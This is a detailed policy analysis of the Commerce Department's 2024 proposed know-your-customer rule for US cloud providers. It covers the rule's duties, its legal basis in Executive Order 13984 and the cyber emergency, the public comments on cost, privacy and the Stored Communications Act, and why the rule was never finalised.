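# The US Cloud Customer Identification Rule After the Revocation of Executive Order 14110

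## What the January 2024 proposal would have required

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, that would have required American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to notify the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber use. The proposal was based on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, on malicious cyber activity, and Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on AI. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. The cybersecurity order remains in force, and Commerce has issued no final rule.

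### Rented servers and false names

The proposal applied to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented computing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. A company that rents a virtual server and installs its own programs is buying IaaS, but someone using a web-based word processor is not, because the vendor has already chosen the software. Commerce defined IaaS broadly, including free trials and whole physical machines leased to one customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security also wanted to cover proxy services, which relay a customer's internet traffic, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers. The definition did not include domain name registration.

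Attackers rent servers because servers are easy to get and easy to abandon. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, foreign hackers had used US cloud services to spy, steal intellectual property and target critical infrastructure, and had then moved quickly to replacement servers. Investigators must go through legal process to get a customer's records, and by the time the provider answers, the attacker may have left and destroyed the evidence. Foreign resellers of US cloud capacity make this worse because they may keep no record of who their own customers are. American providers also followed no common standard at sign-up. Companies and others who wrote to Commerce in 2021 reported that practices varied, although providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method, both of which an attacker can supply under an invented name.

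Banks have long had to establish who a customer is before opening an account, and to keep the record in case the police ask for it. Such duties are known as know your customer, or KYC, requirements. In its announcement of the proposal, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that other industries already had KYC requirements directed at risks such as fraud and the facilitation of terrorism. The National Law Review compared the proposed checks with the customer information that banks maintain. The cloud version was lighter in one respect, because Commerce decided against collecting national identification numbers, which it judged unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verification.

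### The duties

The proposal centered on the customer identification program (CIP), a provider's written procedures for establishing who its customers are and verifying the identity of the foreign ones. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the draft text reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies, would have let each provider choose its own methods, with or without documents, as long as they allowed it to "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of each customer. The provider would have had to keep each customer's identification records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it.

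The proposal targeted foreign customers, but providers would have had to ask every customer for some information to identify them. The draft regulation therefore called for procedures to distinguish US persons from others, and it exempted an account once the provider had established that the customer and all its owners were US persons. Anyone located in the United States counted as a US person, including a foreign national in Chicago renting a server. It is unclear how much information providers would have had to collect from US persons. In the explanatory part of the notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the minimum list of personal data to all prospective customers, while the draft regulation required the full list only from foreign ones.

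American providers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers maintained CIPs of the same standard. Under the text in AGORA, a provider would have had ten days to give Commerce a reseller's CIP on request. It would have had to take steps to close a reseller's account if there was evidence that the reseller had no working CIP or was making no good-faith effort to keep attackers off the service. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

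Each provider would also have had to certify to Commerce every year that it had reviewed and updated its CIP. The certification would have included the provider's number of customers, a list of all its foreign resellers, the number of foreign accounts still unverified, and the tools it used to detect malicious activity and large training runs. A new provider would have had to file a certification before serving its first foreign customer.

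A provider could have applied for an exemption from most of these requirements. To qualify, it would have needed a program for detecting and responding to signs of abuse, such as suspicious identity documents or anomalous account activity. The Secretary of Commerce would also have had to find, after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, that the program followed good security practice. The exemption would have lifted the identity checks and the certifications but not the duty to report AI training.

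Special measures would have let the Secretary prohibit cloud accounts or attach conditions to them. A measure could apply to customers in a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people used or resold US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or to particular foreign persons with a pattern of doing so. It would have lapsed after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The notice contradicts itself on when a measure would start. In the explanatory part, a determination takes effect 30 days after publication, whereas the draft regulation imposes the measure at once but gives providers at least 180 days before they must act on it.

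The training report was the AI part of the proposal. A provider would have had to notify Commerce whenever it knew that a deal with a foreign person had led, or might lead, to the training of a large model whose abilities could serve malicious cyber activity. The draft in AGORA roughly describes these models as having at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities or automating fraud by impersonation. It left the exact technical conditions to later interpretive rules, which Commerce could revise as the technology changed, so a provider reading the proposal in 2024 could not have determined exactly which models it covered.

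Violations would have carried the penalties of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate certain foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violators faced a fine of up to $1 million and, if they were individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

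The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure covers a core group of cloud providers, and the high figure adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which, according to the bureau, do not resell cloud infrastructure. The bureau's cost estimate therefore ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million, with one-time costs spread over ten years. It estimated that identifying and recording a customer would take about 20 minutes, and a training report another 20. It expected to require compliance within a year of publishing any final rule.

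### One foreign customer, from sign-up to training report

Suppose a software company in Brazil wants to rent servers from an American provider. Two founders own 40 percent each and an outside investor owns the remaining 20. Under the draft regulation in AGORA, the company would give its business name, its principal place of business, the country under whose laws it exists, the locations from which it will use the service, its means of payment, an email address and a telephone number. The founders would also have to identify themselves, because each owns at least 25 percent, which makes them "beneficial owners", the people who really own or control a customer. The investor would not have to be identified unless the 20 percent stake came with substantial control over the company.

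The provider would then verify the company's information before opening the account. If verification failed, the provider would, depending on its CIP, either refuse the account or allow restricted use while it tried again, closing the account if it still could not identify the company. Once the account was open, the provider would record the internet addresses from which the company managed or used it, with the date and time. The company would have to tell the provider if it later gained a new owner.

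The company only hosts an app for a year, then signs a contract to train an AI model on the provider's chips. The planned model doesn't meet Commerce's technical conditions, so the provider owes no report. Halfway through training, the engineers change the procedure, and the provider now has reason to believe that the finished model will meet the conditions. The transaction becomes reportable at that point, as Commerce explained in an example almost exactly like this one. The provider could not avoid reporting by choosing not to look, because the draft defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, and the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that it would infer such awareness from a person's willful avoidance of the facts.

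The provider has 15 calendar days to report. It sends Commerce the company's identifying and payment details, the estimated number of computational operations in the run, the expected start and end dates, and the model of chip. It also describes how the trained model's weights (its learned parameters) will be stored and protected, and lists any security breach in the past four years that exposed model weights or source code. Commerce can ask follow-up questions, and the provider has another 15 days to answer.

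The draft contained no license requirement or waiting period for training runs, so the government would have learned about the model from the report, but the company could have kept training it. To make the provider cut the company off under this rule, the Secretary would have had to impose a special measure, which required a finding about malicious cyber activity.

If the company had rented through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have reported to the American provider within 15 days, and the provider would have passed the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The rule would also have covered arrangements other than ordinary rental. In another of Commerce's examples, a US cloud company invests in a foreign firm and pays part of the investment in computing credits. The cloud company would have had to report this if it had reason to believe that the firm would use the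 credits to train a model of the relevant kind.

### How a US rule is made

None of these duties took effect, because the proposal stopped partway through the federal rulemaking process. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains that agencies get their power to regulate from statutes or, in some cases, from authority that the President delegates to them. Here the President held powers under IEEPA and used executive orders to direct the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations that would impose the duties on cloud companies.

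Before drafting a rule, an agency may publish an advance notice asking the public for ideas. Commerce published one on 24 September 2021 and received 21 comments. The AI order came two years later, so the notice did not seek ideas on the training report requirement, and the public first saw a draft of it in January 2024.

The agency next publishes a proposed rule that sets out its plan, reasons and legal authority. Anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 60 days, though Commerce allowed three months, until 29 April 2024. The agency must weigh the arguments and evidence on the record rather than count the comments for and against. According to the Office of the Federal Register, persuasive criticism may lead the agency to change or drop the rule. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews any rule it considers significant, including this one, before the agency proposes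 it and again before the agency makes it final. The agency then publishes the final rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with answers to the main comments. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

Only a final rule creates obligations. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the rulemaking process as the steps an agency must complete to establish "a final, legally binding rule". The 2024 notice was only a proposal, so no provider has had to write a CIP because of it, and Commerce could not penalize a provider under it for failing to report a training run.

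The proposal begins at page 5698 of volume 89 of the Federal Register, under docket number 240119-0020. The comments are in a separate online docket, DOC-2021-0007. The proposal's RIN, the number used to identify a rulemaking across government records, is 0694-AJ35. Commerce planned to add the rules to Part 7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (15 CFR Part 7) as subpart D, from § 7.300 to § 7.310.

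That citation is now out of date. In July 2024 Commerce moved the existing contents of Part 7 to a new Part 791. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) describes the change as purely procedural, with no effect on the wording of proposed rules. In the online Code as it stood on 16 July 2026 (eCFR, *Information and Communications Technology and Services Regulations*), subpart D of Part 791 covers connected vehicles, and no subpart covers cloud customers.

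## Executive Order 13984 and the cyber emergency that keeps it in force

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. His national security advisor, O'Brien (2021), announced that the order closed a longstanding loophole in the security of American cloud services. He claimed that abuse of US cloud infrastructure had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the intrusions at the security company FireEye and the software maker SolarWinds. It is hard to believe that this was true of every incident, and O'Brien offered no evidence. The identity checks, exemptions and special measures in the 2024 proposal all come from this order, which Trump left to the next administration to carry out.

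### What Trump ordered

Section 1 of *Executive Order 13984* (2021) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days, until 18 July 2021, to propose regulations requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. The regulations had to set minimum standards for opening and maintaining accounts, require providers to keep records on each foreign customer, including payment details such as cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and limit third parties' access to those records.

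In 2024, Commerce proposed requiring most of these records, but not the national identification number, which Trump had included in their minimum contents. He had also told the Secretary to consider the need to avoid "an undue burden" on providers, and Commerce gave much the same reason for dropping the number. It is debatable whether that general instruction can override the specific requirement to record the number.

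Section 1 also allowed the Secretary to exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer. The order gave good security practice as one possible ground and allowed others. In 2024 Commerce based its exemption procedure on the security ground.

Section 2 set the same 180-day deadline for proposing rules on special measures. Before using one, the Secretary would have to consult six other senior officials, including the Secretaries of State and the Treasury, and make a finding about a foreign country or a foreign person. For a country, the Secretary would consider how much malicious activity came from it and whether attackers had obtained US cloud services there, including through resellers. Other factors were whether the country had a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States (an agreement to help with criminal investigations) and how successful American investigators had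 been when they sought information there. For a person, the factors included the extent to which that person's services had legitimate business uses and whether a milder step would be enough.

The measure against a country is much less targeted than the other, because it could apply to every foreign customer located there, including those with no connection to any attack. Trump therefore required the Secretary to weigh the harm to legitimate business and the competitive disadvantage to American providers before choosing a measure.

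Section 2 also bars the Secretary of Commerce from requiring providers to take any special measure until 180 days after issuing the final regulations on identity checks. Commerce therefore can't use the order to block accounts without first issuing the identity rule. It has issued no final rule, so the 180 days have not begun.

In Section 3, Trump gave the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security 120 days to begin consulting industry on how cloud providers could share more information with each other and with the government. Their recommendations were due 240 days after the order, on 16 September 2021, and had to address whether companies needed more protection from lawsuits for sharing information. Commerce kept this work separate from its rulemaking. Section 4 required Commerce to work out what the order would cost and include that amount in its annual budget requests.

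The definitions in section 5 of the order account for much of the 2024 proposal's breadth. A "United States person" includes the foreign branches of American companies, but the definition does not mention foreign subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities. The order defines "malicious cyber-enabled activities" as any unauthorized attempt to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. This definition has no minimum level of harm, although the order's title refers to "significant" activities. Section 2 sets the limits by requiring either a significant number of offenders in a country or a pattern of conduct by a person.

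Two days after the signing, the law firm Wiley Rein warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the definition of IaaS might cover cloud-based email, messaging and some social media. The firm found little in the order to distinguish IaaS from other cloud services. That reading looks too broad, because the definition requires that the customer be able to run software "that is not predefined", and an ordinary email account does not allow this.

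Section 6 added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the Treasury consults on its reports to Congress about the cyber emergency. Section 7 contains the general provisions. One authorizes the Secretary to issue rules and use the President's IEEPA powers to carry out the order, and another states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

### A duty to propose and a power to finish

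Trump told the Secretary of Commerce to "propose for notice and comment" regulations on both identity checks and special measures. Commerce proposed both in January 2024, about two and a half years late. On a plain reading, that fulfilled the duty, and the order sets no date for a final rule.

Some readers took the order to require more than a proposal. The lawyers Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021) wrote in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* that it directed Commerce to "promulgate" identification duties, meaning to issue them as law. Commerce was inconsistent. Its 2021 advance notice described the Secretary's task as to "implement" regulations in one place and to "promulgate" them in another, while its press release on the notice, *Commerce Department Seeks Input in Development of Cyber Rules* (2021), used only "propose". The Bureau of Industry and Security, which used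 comments on the notice in drafting the proposal, had settled on "propose" by 2024, explaining that section 1 "requires the Secretary to propose" the regulations.

Parts of the order support the stronger reading. In the opening paragraph Trump wrote that the United States "must ensure" that providers verify their customers, which a proposal alone can't achieve. The waiting period for special measures presupposes "final regulations". Section 7 directs every agency to take all appropriate measures within its authority to carry out the order. A Secretary who published a proposal and then took no further action would have complied with the wording of section 1 without achieving its purpose.

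The narrower reading is still the better one. The White House order requires the Secretary to propose a rule by a deadline, but only authorizes the Secretary to issue one, with no deadline. The drafters knew how to refer to issuing a rule, because section 7 authorizes the Secretary to take actions "including the promulgation of rules and regulations". The narrower reading also fits Trump's decision to have the public comment on the rule, which would be hard to reconcile with a command to issue it whatever the comments showed.

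The 2024 proposal arguably did not fully meet even the duty to propose, since it left out the national identification number. The omission has little practical effect, because nobody can sue to enforce the order alone. A company whose attacker used a rented American server could not use it to make Commerce finish the rule, and a cloud provider could not use it to enforce the instruction about undue burdens. The President could order Commerce to issue a final rule by a certain date, and Congress could require one by statute, but Executive Order 13984 sets no deadline for a final rule.

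### The emergency underneath

A President needs legal authority to make private companies keep records on their customers, and Executive Order 13984 relies mainly on IEEPA for it. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the President may use IEEPA's powers only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and only after declaring a national emergency over it. Those powers include making people keep full records of transactions within the statute's scope and report on them under oath, which is close to what a CIP would do. The requirement of a foreign threat helps explain why Trump ordered checks on foreign customers rather than on everyone.

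Trump based the cloud order on an existing emergency, which Barack Obama had declared on 1 April 2015 in *Executive Order 13694* (2015) over malicious cyber activity from outside the United States. Obama's order imposed sanctions, freezing the American property of people whom the Treasury Secretary found responsible for serious cyberattacks, such as those that disrupted critical infrastructure or stole trade secrets for profit. Trump's 2021 order used the same emergency to cover cloud providers and their customers, which Obama's order had not mentioned. It gave the new powers to the Commerce Department, while the Treasury continued to run the sanctions.

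Joe Biden also kept the arrangement in place. Four days before leaving office, he told Congress that he was taking further steps under the emergency through Executive Order 14144. His message, *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (White House, 2025), described Obama's order as amended by Trump's. The new steps it reported were changes to the criteria for sanctions.

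Under the National Emergencies Act, a national emergency ends on its anniversary unless, within the preceding 90 days, the President publishes a notice of continuation in the Federal Register and sends it to Congress. The President can also end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can end one by enacting a joint resolution. Each house is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. When the President or Congress ends an emergency, officials must stop using the powers that depended on it, although penalties already incurred still apply. If this emergency ended, Commerce would lose the basis for a final cloud rule even if nobody revoked Executive Order 13984.

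Trump has renewed the emergency twice in his second term, first through the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025), dated 27 March 2025. A second White House notice with the same title (2026), dated 24 March 2026, extends the emergency until 1 April 2027, unless someone ends it sooner. The period for the next renewal opens on 1 January 2027.

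In the 2026 notice, Trump said the foreign cyber threat was still unusual and extraordinary and the emergency "must continue in effect". He named Executive Order 13984 among the additional steps presidents had taken to address the threat. The renewal preserves the power behind the cloud order, subject to any limits the courts place on IEEPA, so Commerce would not need a new emergency declaration to finish the identity rule.

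The inclusion of Executive Order 13984 in the White House renewal notice is poor evidence that anyone plans to use that power. The notice also lists Executive Order 14110, with a remark that Trump had revoked it. The list is therefore a history of the emergency, and an order's inclusion doesn't show whether the administration wants to carry it out. The wording is also nearly identical to the previous year's, and the main addition is Executive Order 14306 of June 2025. Trump had a good reason to renew the emergency regardless of Executive Order 13984, because the Treasury's cyber sanctions depend on the same emergency.

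Such renewals are routine. Casey (2024), writing for the Congressional Research Service, noted that the first emergency under these statutes, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, was in its fifth decade. Until 2023, Congress had never tried to terminate an emergency that invoked IEEPA. Trump left his own cloud order in force when he revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but this required no action.

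### Three years to a proposal

On 20 January 2021, the day after Trump signed Executive Order 13984, the Biden administration paused regulatory actions so that its officials could review them. Wiley Rein's *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* described it as unclear whether the order would stay in force or whether Commerce would write the rules. Commerce had not proposed any by the 18 July deadline.

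The advance notice followed in September, with a month for public comment. The order had not required this preliminary step, and because the notice was a list of questions, it did not satisfy the overdue requirement for a proposed regulation.

The order had left much open, as Commerce's questions show. In the notice that preceded the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, Commerce asked whether providers could check foreign customers without in practice checking everybody, whether they knew who was using the capacity they sold through resellers, and whether European privacy law would interfere with keeping the records. It did not know how to enforce the rule, and might either act only after tracing an attack to a provider or audit providers periodically. It was also unclear whether the rule should cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries. For special measures, Commerce asked whether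 the customer's location or the servers' location determined if an account was "in the United States."

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, commenters generally supported checking all prospective customers, but some thought any rule would fail because capable attackers would get around it. Most expected the rule to burden providers, and some wanted flexibility to match the checks to the risk. Many hoped that following best practices would exempt them from the costs, while others opposed any exemptions as contrary to the order's purpose. Some predicted that special measures would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies.

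Commerce used a fair amount of this. It let providers fit their CIPs to their size and risk, kept the exemptions, and drew on the Treasury's sanctions procedures when it designed the special measures. It also responded briefly to the privacy concerns, saying that the data either was not protected or fell under an exemption in the relevant law.

The proposal took another two years and four months. During that time, in December 2022, the White House asked the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, an industry panel that advises the President, to study how foreign attackers abuse American infrastructure. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NSTAC report details abuse of domestic infrastructure findings and recommendations*, the panel concluded that no single measure would solve the problem and called for a central strategy. It was also skeptical of the rule that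 Commerce was preparing. The CyberWire's *NSTAC report offers guidance on combating abuse of domestic infrastructure* reports the panel's judgment that KYC requirements "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers and would probably do harm. The advice came from the industry that would have had to comply, but some commenters had already raised the same doubt in 2021.

The administration went ahead anyway. Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy had made it a priority to get cloud providers to adopt a risk-based approach to security, partly by implementing Executive Order 13984. In July 2023 the White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan* (2023) gave Commerce a new target of publishing the proposed rule by the fourth quarter of fiscal 2023, which ended on 30 September. The task covered only requirements for providers and resellers and standards for exemptions,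 and included nothing about AI.

Commerce missed this target by four months. Biden signed the AI order in the meantime, so the proposal also contained the training report when it came out on 29 January 2024, three years and ten days after Trump signed the cloud order. Friedman (2024) called the proposal "long-awaited" in *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers*, a report for the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity.

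The White House then apparently treated the task as complete. In May 2024 it updated its plan, and *National Cybersecurity Strategy Implementation Plan Version 2* (2024) lists the proposed cloud rule by title alone, as it does other completed tasks. The White House added follow-up tasks for several of these, such as implementing the cyber strategy that the Defense Department had published, but it added none for the cloud rule. The omission does not prove that the White House had lost interest, because the comment period had only just closed and Commerce still had to work through the comments. But the same plan did include the final version of another rule, required by statute, on cyber incident reporting by critical infrastructure companies. Neither the plan nor the order on which the cloud rule rested gave Commerce a deadline for finishing it.

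## Why no final rule came before January 2025

Public comment on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025. That gave Commerce just under nine months to finish the rule while both presidential orders were in force, and it was aiming for December 2024. According to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), the department received 522 submissions. The law firm expected a final rule but could not tell whether Commerce would narrow it.

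Trade associations, think tanks and civil liberties groups mostly agreed that foreign attackers should not be able to exploit American servers, but they disagreed with Commerce about whether identity checks would help, how much the checks would cost and whether the training reports were legal.

### The cost estimate

The Bureau of Industry and Security built its estimate from seven tasks. The figures below are annual, with one-time costs spread over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate.

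| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Writing a CIP | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the CIP | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
| Educating foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Processing reports from resellers and on AI training | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
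| Total | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

The bureau's published minimum of $270,672 comes from the same calculation at a discount rate of 3 percent.

The two totals differ mainly because they assume different numbers of firms and different numbers of customers for each firm to check. The bureau priced one check at about $39, for 20 minutes of a manager's time. In the low case, 20 firms each open 100 accounts a year that are subject to the rule, or 2,000 checks across the whole American cloud industry. It is very hard to believe that an industry that includes Amazon and Microsoft gains so few foreign customers. The high case has 1,837 firms, nearly all telecommunications resellers, each opening 1,000 such accounts a year.

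The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized hosting, cloud and domain name companies, argued that even the high case was far too low. It said the census category for computing infrastructure and web hosting contains over 17,000 entities and fits the proposed definition better than telecommunications resellers do. If the rule covered web hosting, every new website hosted by an American company could need a check, and there are nearly 200 million live websites. The coalition also reported one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a CIP. The bureau had estimated 80 hours of a manager's time, worth $9,440.

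The coalition's comparison with banks is less convincing. It cited a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, in which a KYC review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took between 31 and 210 days. At $500 a check, the annual cost of checking customers in the bureau's high case would rise from $71.5 million to about $918 million. But in the same survey, nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 people working on KYC, and most completed between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. Even a bank with the smallest staff and the most reviews in those ranges would complete only eight per employee per month. Those reviews are in-depth investigations, and the proposal required much less at sign-up.

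Commerce had anticipated some complaints about cost. It thought many providers already collected most of the information. It also allowed American resellers to adopt their supplier's CIP and invited corrections to its assumptions. But it would not exempt small firms, because it believed attackers could use even a small provider to threaten the wider network. Commerce conceded that it lacked the data to value the rule's benefits precisely, so it had no figure to compare with its range of cost estimates.

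### Whether attackers would get around the checks

Identity checks work only if people can't easily fake an identity, and the people Commerce wanted to catch are good at it. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, submitted by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), lists some ways around a check, including stolen payment details, shell companies, and verified accounts bought on the black market. ITIF doubted that the rule would have stopped a group like Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts and kept their access to some victims' systems for at least five years.

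The proposal itself also had a weakness. It required verification only for foreigners, so an attacker could avoid it by pretending to be American. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) that attackers might recruit Americans as front men, or invent an American persona and sign up from a US internet address. The coalition would have made this easier with its suggestion that Commerce let providers treat any customer who signed up from a US internet address as a US person, at least for services not sold to the mass market.

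Commerce had heard the objection that capable attackers would get through anyway in 2021. The risk-based checks it proposed would let providers adapt as attackers changed their methods, but that does not show that they would stop capable attackers. The coalition complained that after three years the record still contained no evidence that CIPs reduce abuse.

But the rule was also meant to leave records for investigators. Commerce justified keeping records for two years on the grounds that law enforcement might need that long to obtain them. A customer who gives a false name still leaves payment details and internet addresses, which can connect one attack to another. The evasion argument is therefore stronger against the rule as a barrier than as a source of evidence, although an attacker with a stolen card and a good proxy would leave little of use.

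Several critics preferred the exemption for providers with abuse-deterrence programs to the rule itself. The Institute for Security and Technology recommended that the presumption "be flipped" in favor of such programs. It wanted Commerce to pause the one-year compliance period while a provider made a good-faith effort to set one up. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least two years to build a CIP after Commerce decided on an exemption request. Both objected that the draft lacked clear standards for approval and let Commerce revoke an exemption without a proper process. The coalition added that the exemption might provide no relief, because the risk factors a provider had to consider included suspicious identity documents, which it would see only if it was already collecting them.

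Some commenters had wanted a broader rule. The coalition cites a February 2022 filing in which the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, favored defining IaaS to cover domain registration, online advertising and payment processors. Commerce's narrower definition left out domain registration.

### Privacy and competition

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supported the rule's aim but objected to keeping personal data on every foreign customer for two years after an account closed, even though only a few of them would ever attack anyone (CDT 2024). It also thought that the stored records would attract hackers and that the requirement clashed with European privacy law, which often requires companies to delete personal data they are not using. In its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the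 Global Network Initiative, a coalition, worried that people living under repressive governments would have to give their names to use the proxies and similar services they rely on for their safety.

CDT's argument about Americans is weaker. It reasoned that a driver's license can't establish that someone is a US person, since foreign visitors can get one, so providers would end up demanding passports or green cards. But the proposal counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, whatever their nationality. A license with a US address would be decent evidence of that, though not proof of where the customer is today. CDT had a better case when it asked Commerce to make providers destroy Americans' documents promptly after checking them. Commerce had asked whether to require secure deletion of US persons' data but had not proposed it.

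Commerce replied briefly that the data was unprotected or exempt, but it did not analyze the European rules to support this. It did propose limiting access to the records to employees who needed them, and it invited suggestions for verifying customers with less personal data.

The large cloud providers stressed competition. Amazon warned that the rule could undermine national security by "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" and to less secure on-premises servers (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Both companies had an obvious commercial interest in a lighter rule, but German and Japanese industry groups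 that represent many potential customers also objected. They and nine other associations signed CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), which warned that the rule would damage trust in American providers.

ITIF expected European governments to use the rule against American companies. It noted that France had cited the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data that American firms hold abroad, to justify cloud security requirements that in practice shut out American firms. ITIF argued that European governments could use the AI reports as a similar justification.

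This fear is plausible, but neither the coalition nor the Chamber estimated how many customers would leave. Commerce had promised to weigh competitive harm before imposing a special measure, but made no comparable promise about the everyday identity checks, which would have affected far more customers. The Chamber proposed checking only customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting those from allies and trading partners. That would reduce the damage to business, but it would give attackers another way to avoid the checks, by falsely claiming to come from an exempt country.

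### The training report and the law

The training report drew a more specific legal objection. Six days before comments closed, Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the reporting requirement appeared to mandate what that Act forbids. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence.

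The Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects customer records held by companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, a category that closely matches the definition of IaaS providers. These companies may not give the government customer records without legal process, such as a subpoena, unless the customer consents or a narrow exception applies. A training report would have contained such records, including the customer's name, address and means of payment. An executive order or a regulation can't override a statute. Salgado and Litt also thought that IEEPA, an older and more general law, could not displace the later and more specific act.

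CDT made the same argument, but only about disclosure. The act restricts disclosure to the government, so it did not prevent Commerce from making providers collect and keep records. CDT asked the department to drop the training report or confine it to companies outside the act, and noted that investigators could still use subpoenas. Subpoenas would not have replaced the report, because an investigator has to know about a customer before demanding the records, and the report was supposed to reveal customers the government didn't know about. Customer consent might have allowed the disclosure, but the draft called only for telling customers about it.

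Commerce had not prepared an explanation of how the rule fit with the act. Salgado and Litt found nothing in the proposal that acknowledged the conflict, and the Chamber and the associations in CCIA's letter then asked the department for an explanation.

The coalition raised two further objections about IEEPA. First, the statute covers transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, but providers would in practice have had to collect information from Americans to find out who was foreign. Commerce could have partly met this objection by stating clearly that providers need not collect the full list of data from Americans. Second, the statute bars the President from regulating the flow of information across borders, even indirectly, and the coalition argued that this protected services such as proxies. This objection seems harder to apply to a rented server than to a proxy.

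Providers also couldn't know which training runs to report, because Commerce had not yet published the technical conditions. CDT noted that the general definition mentioned disinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), so it could cover almost any model that generates text or images. The coalition said providers lacked the means to monitor what customers run on their servers and should be able to rely on a customer's own statement about its model.

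The Chamber proposed a test based on what providers can normally see. A foreign customer would be reportable if it used a set amount of computation, for example 10<sup>26</sup> operations, on export-controlled AI chips within a limited period, such as three months. The time limit would exclude customers who reached the total slowly through ordinary use. The Chamber also wanted Commerce to exclude fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. ITIF was skeptical of any such threshold because a malicious developer could stay just below it and capabilities would keep changing.

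Commerce intended to publish the conditions as "interpretive rules", which agencies can issue without public comment. The coalition objected that rules creating new legal duties must go through notice and comment, whatever the agency calls them. The preamble supports this objection, because Commerce described its determination as "a binding interpretation" and planned to decide the conditions itself. Seeking comment on the conditions would have answered the objection but taken months.

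### What explains the missed date

It is unclear whether Commerce ever sent a final text to the White House for review or gave an official reason for missing its target. The public filings show what problems the department faced after April 2024 but not which one delayed the rule, so any explanation is an inference.

The breadth of the objections is one likely cause. To answer several of the comments, Commerce would have had to defend or redo its cost estimate, resolve the conflict with the Stored Communications Act and set standards for exemptions. Adopting the more ambitious suggestions, such as making abuse-deterrence programs the default, might have required a second proposal. Some requests were beyond the department's power, such as the Chamber's request that the government revise or rescind Executive Order 13984, which only a President could do.

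The undefined conditions for training reports explain less of the delay. Commerce had planned to publish them separately, so it did not need them to issue the main rule. They would have delayed the rule only if the department accepted that the public had to comment on them first, or decided that a reporting duty was useless without them. They also did not affect the identity checks. The Chamber and the associations had asked Commerce to split the proposal, which would have let the identity rule go ahead while officials reworked the AI part. Commerce issued neither part before the change of administration.

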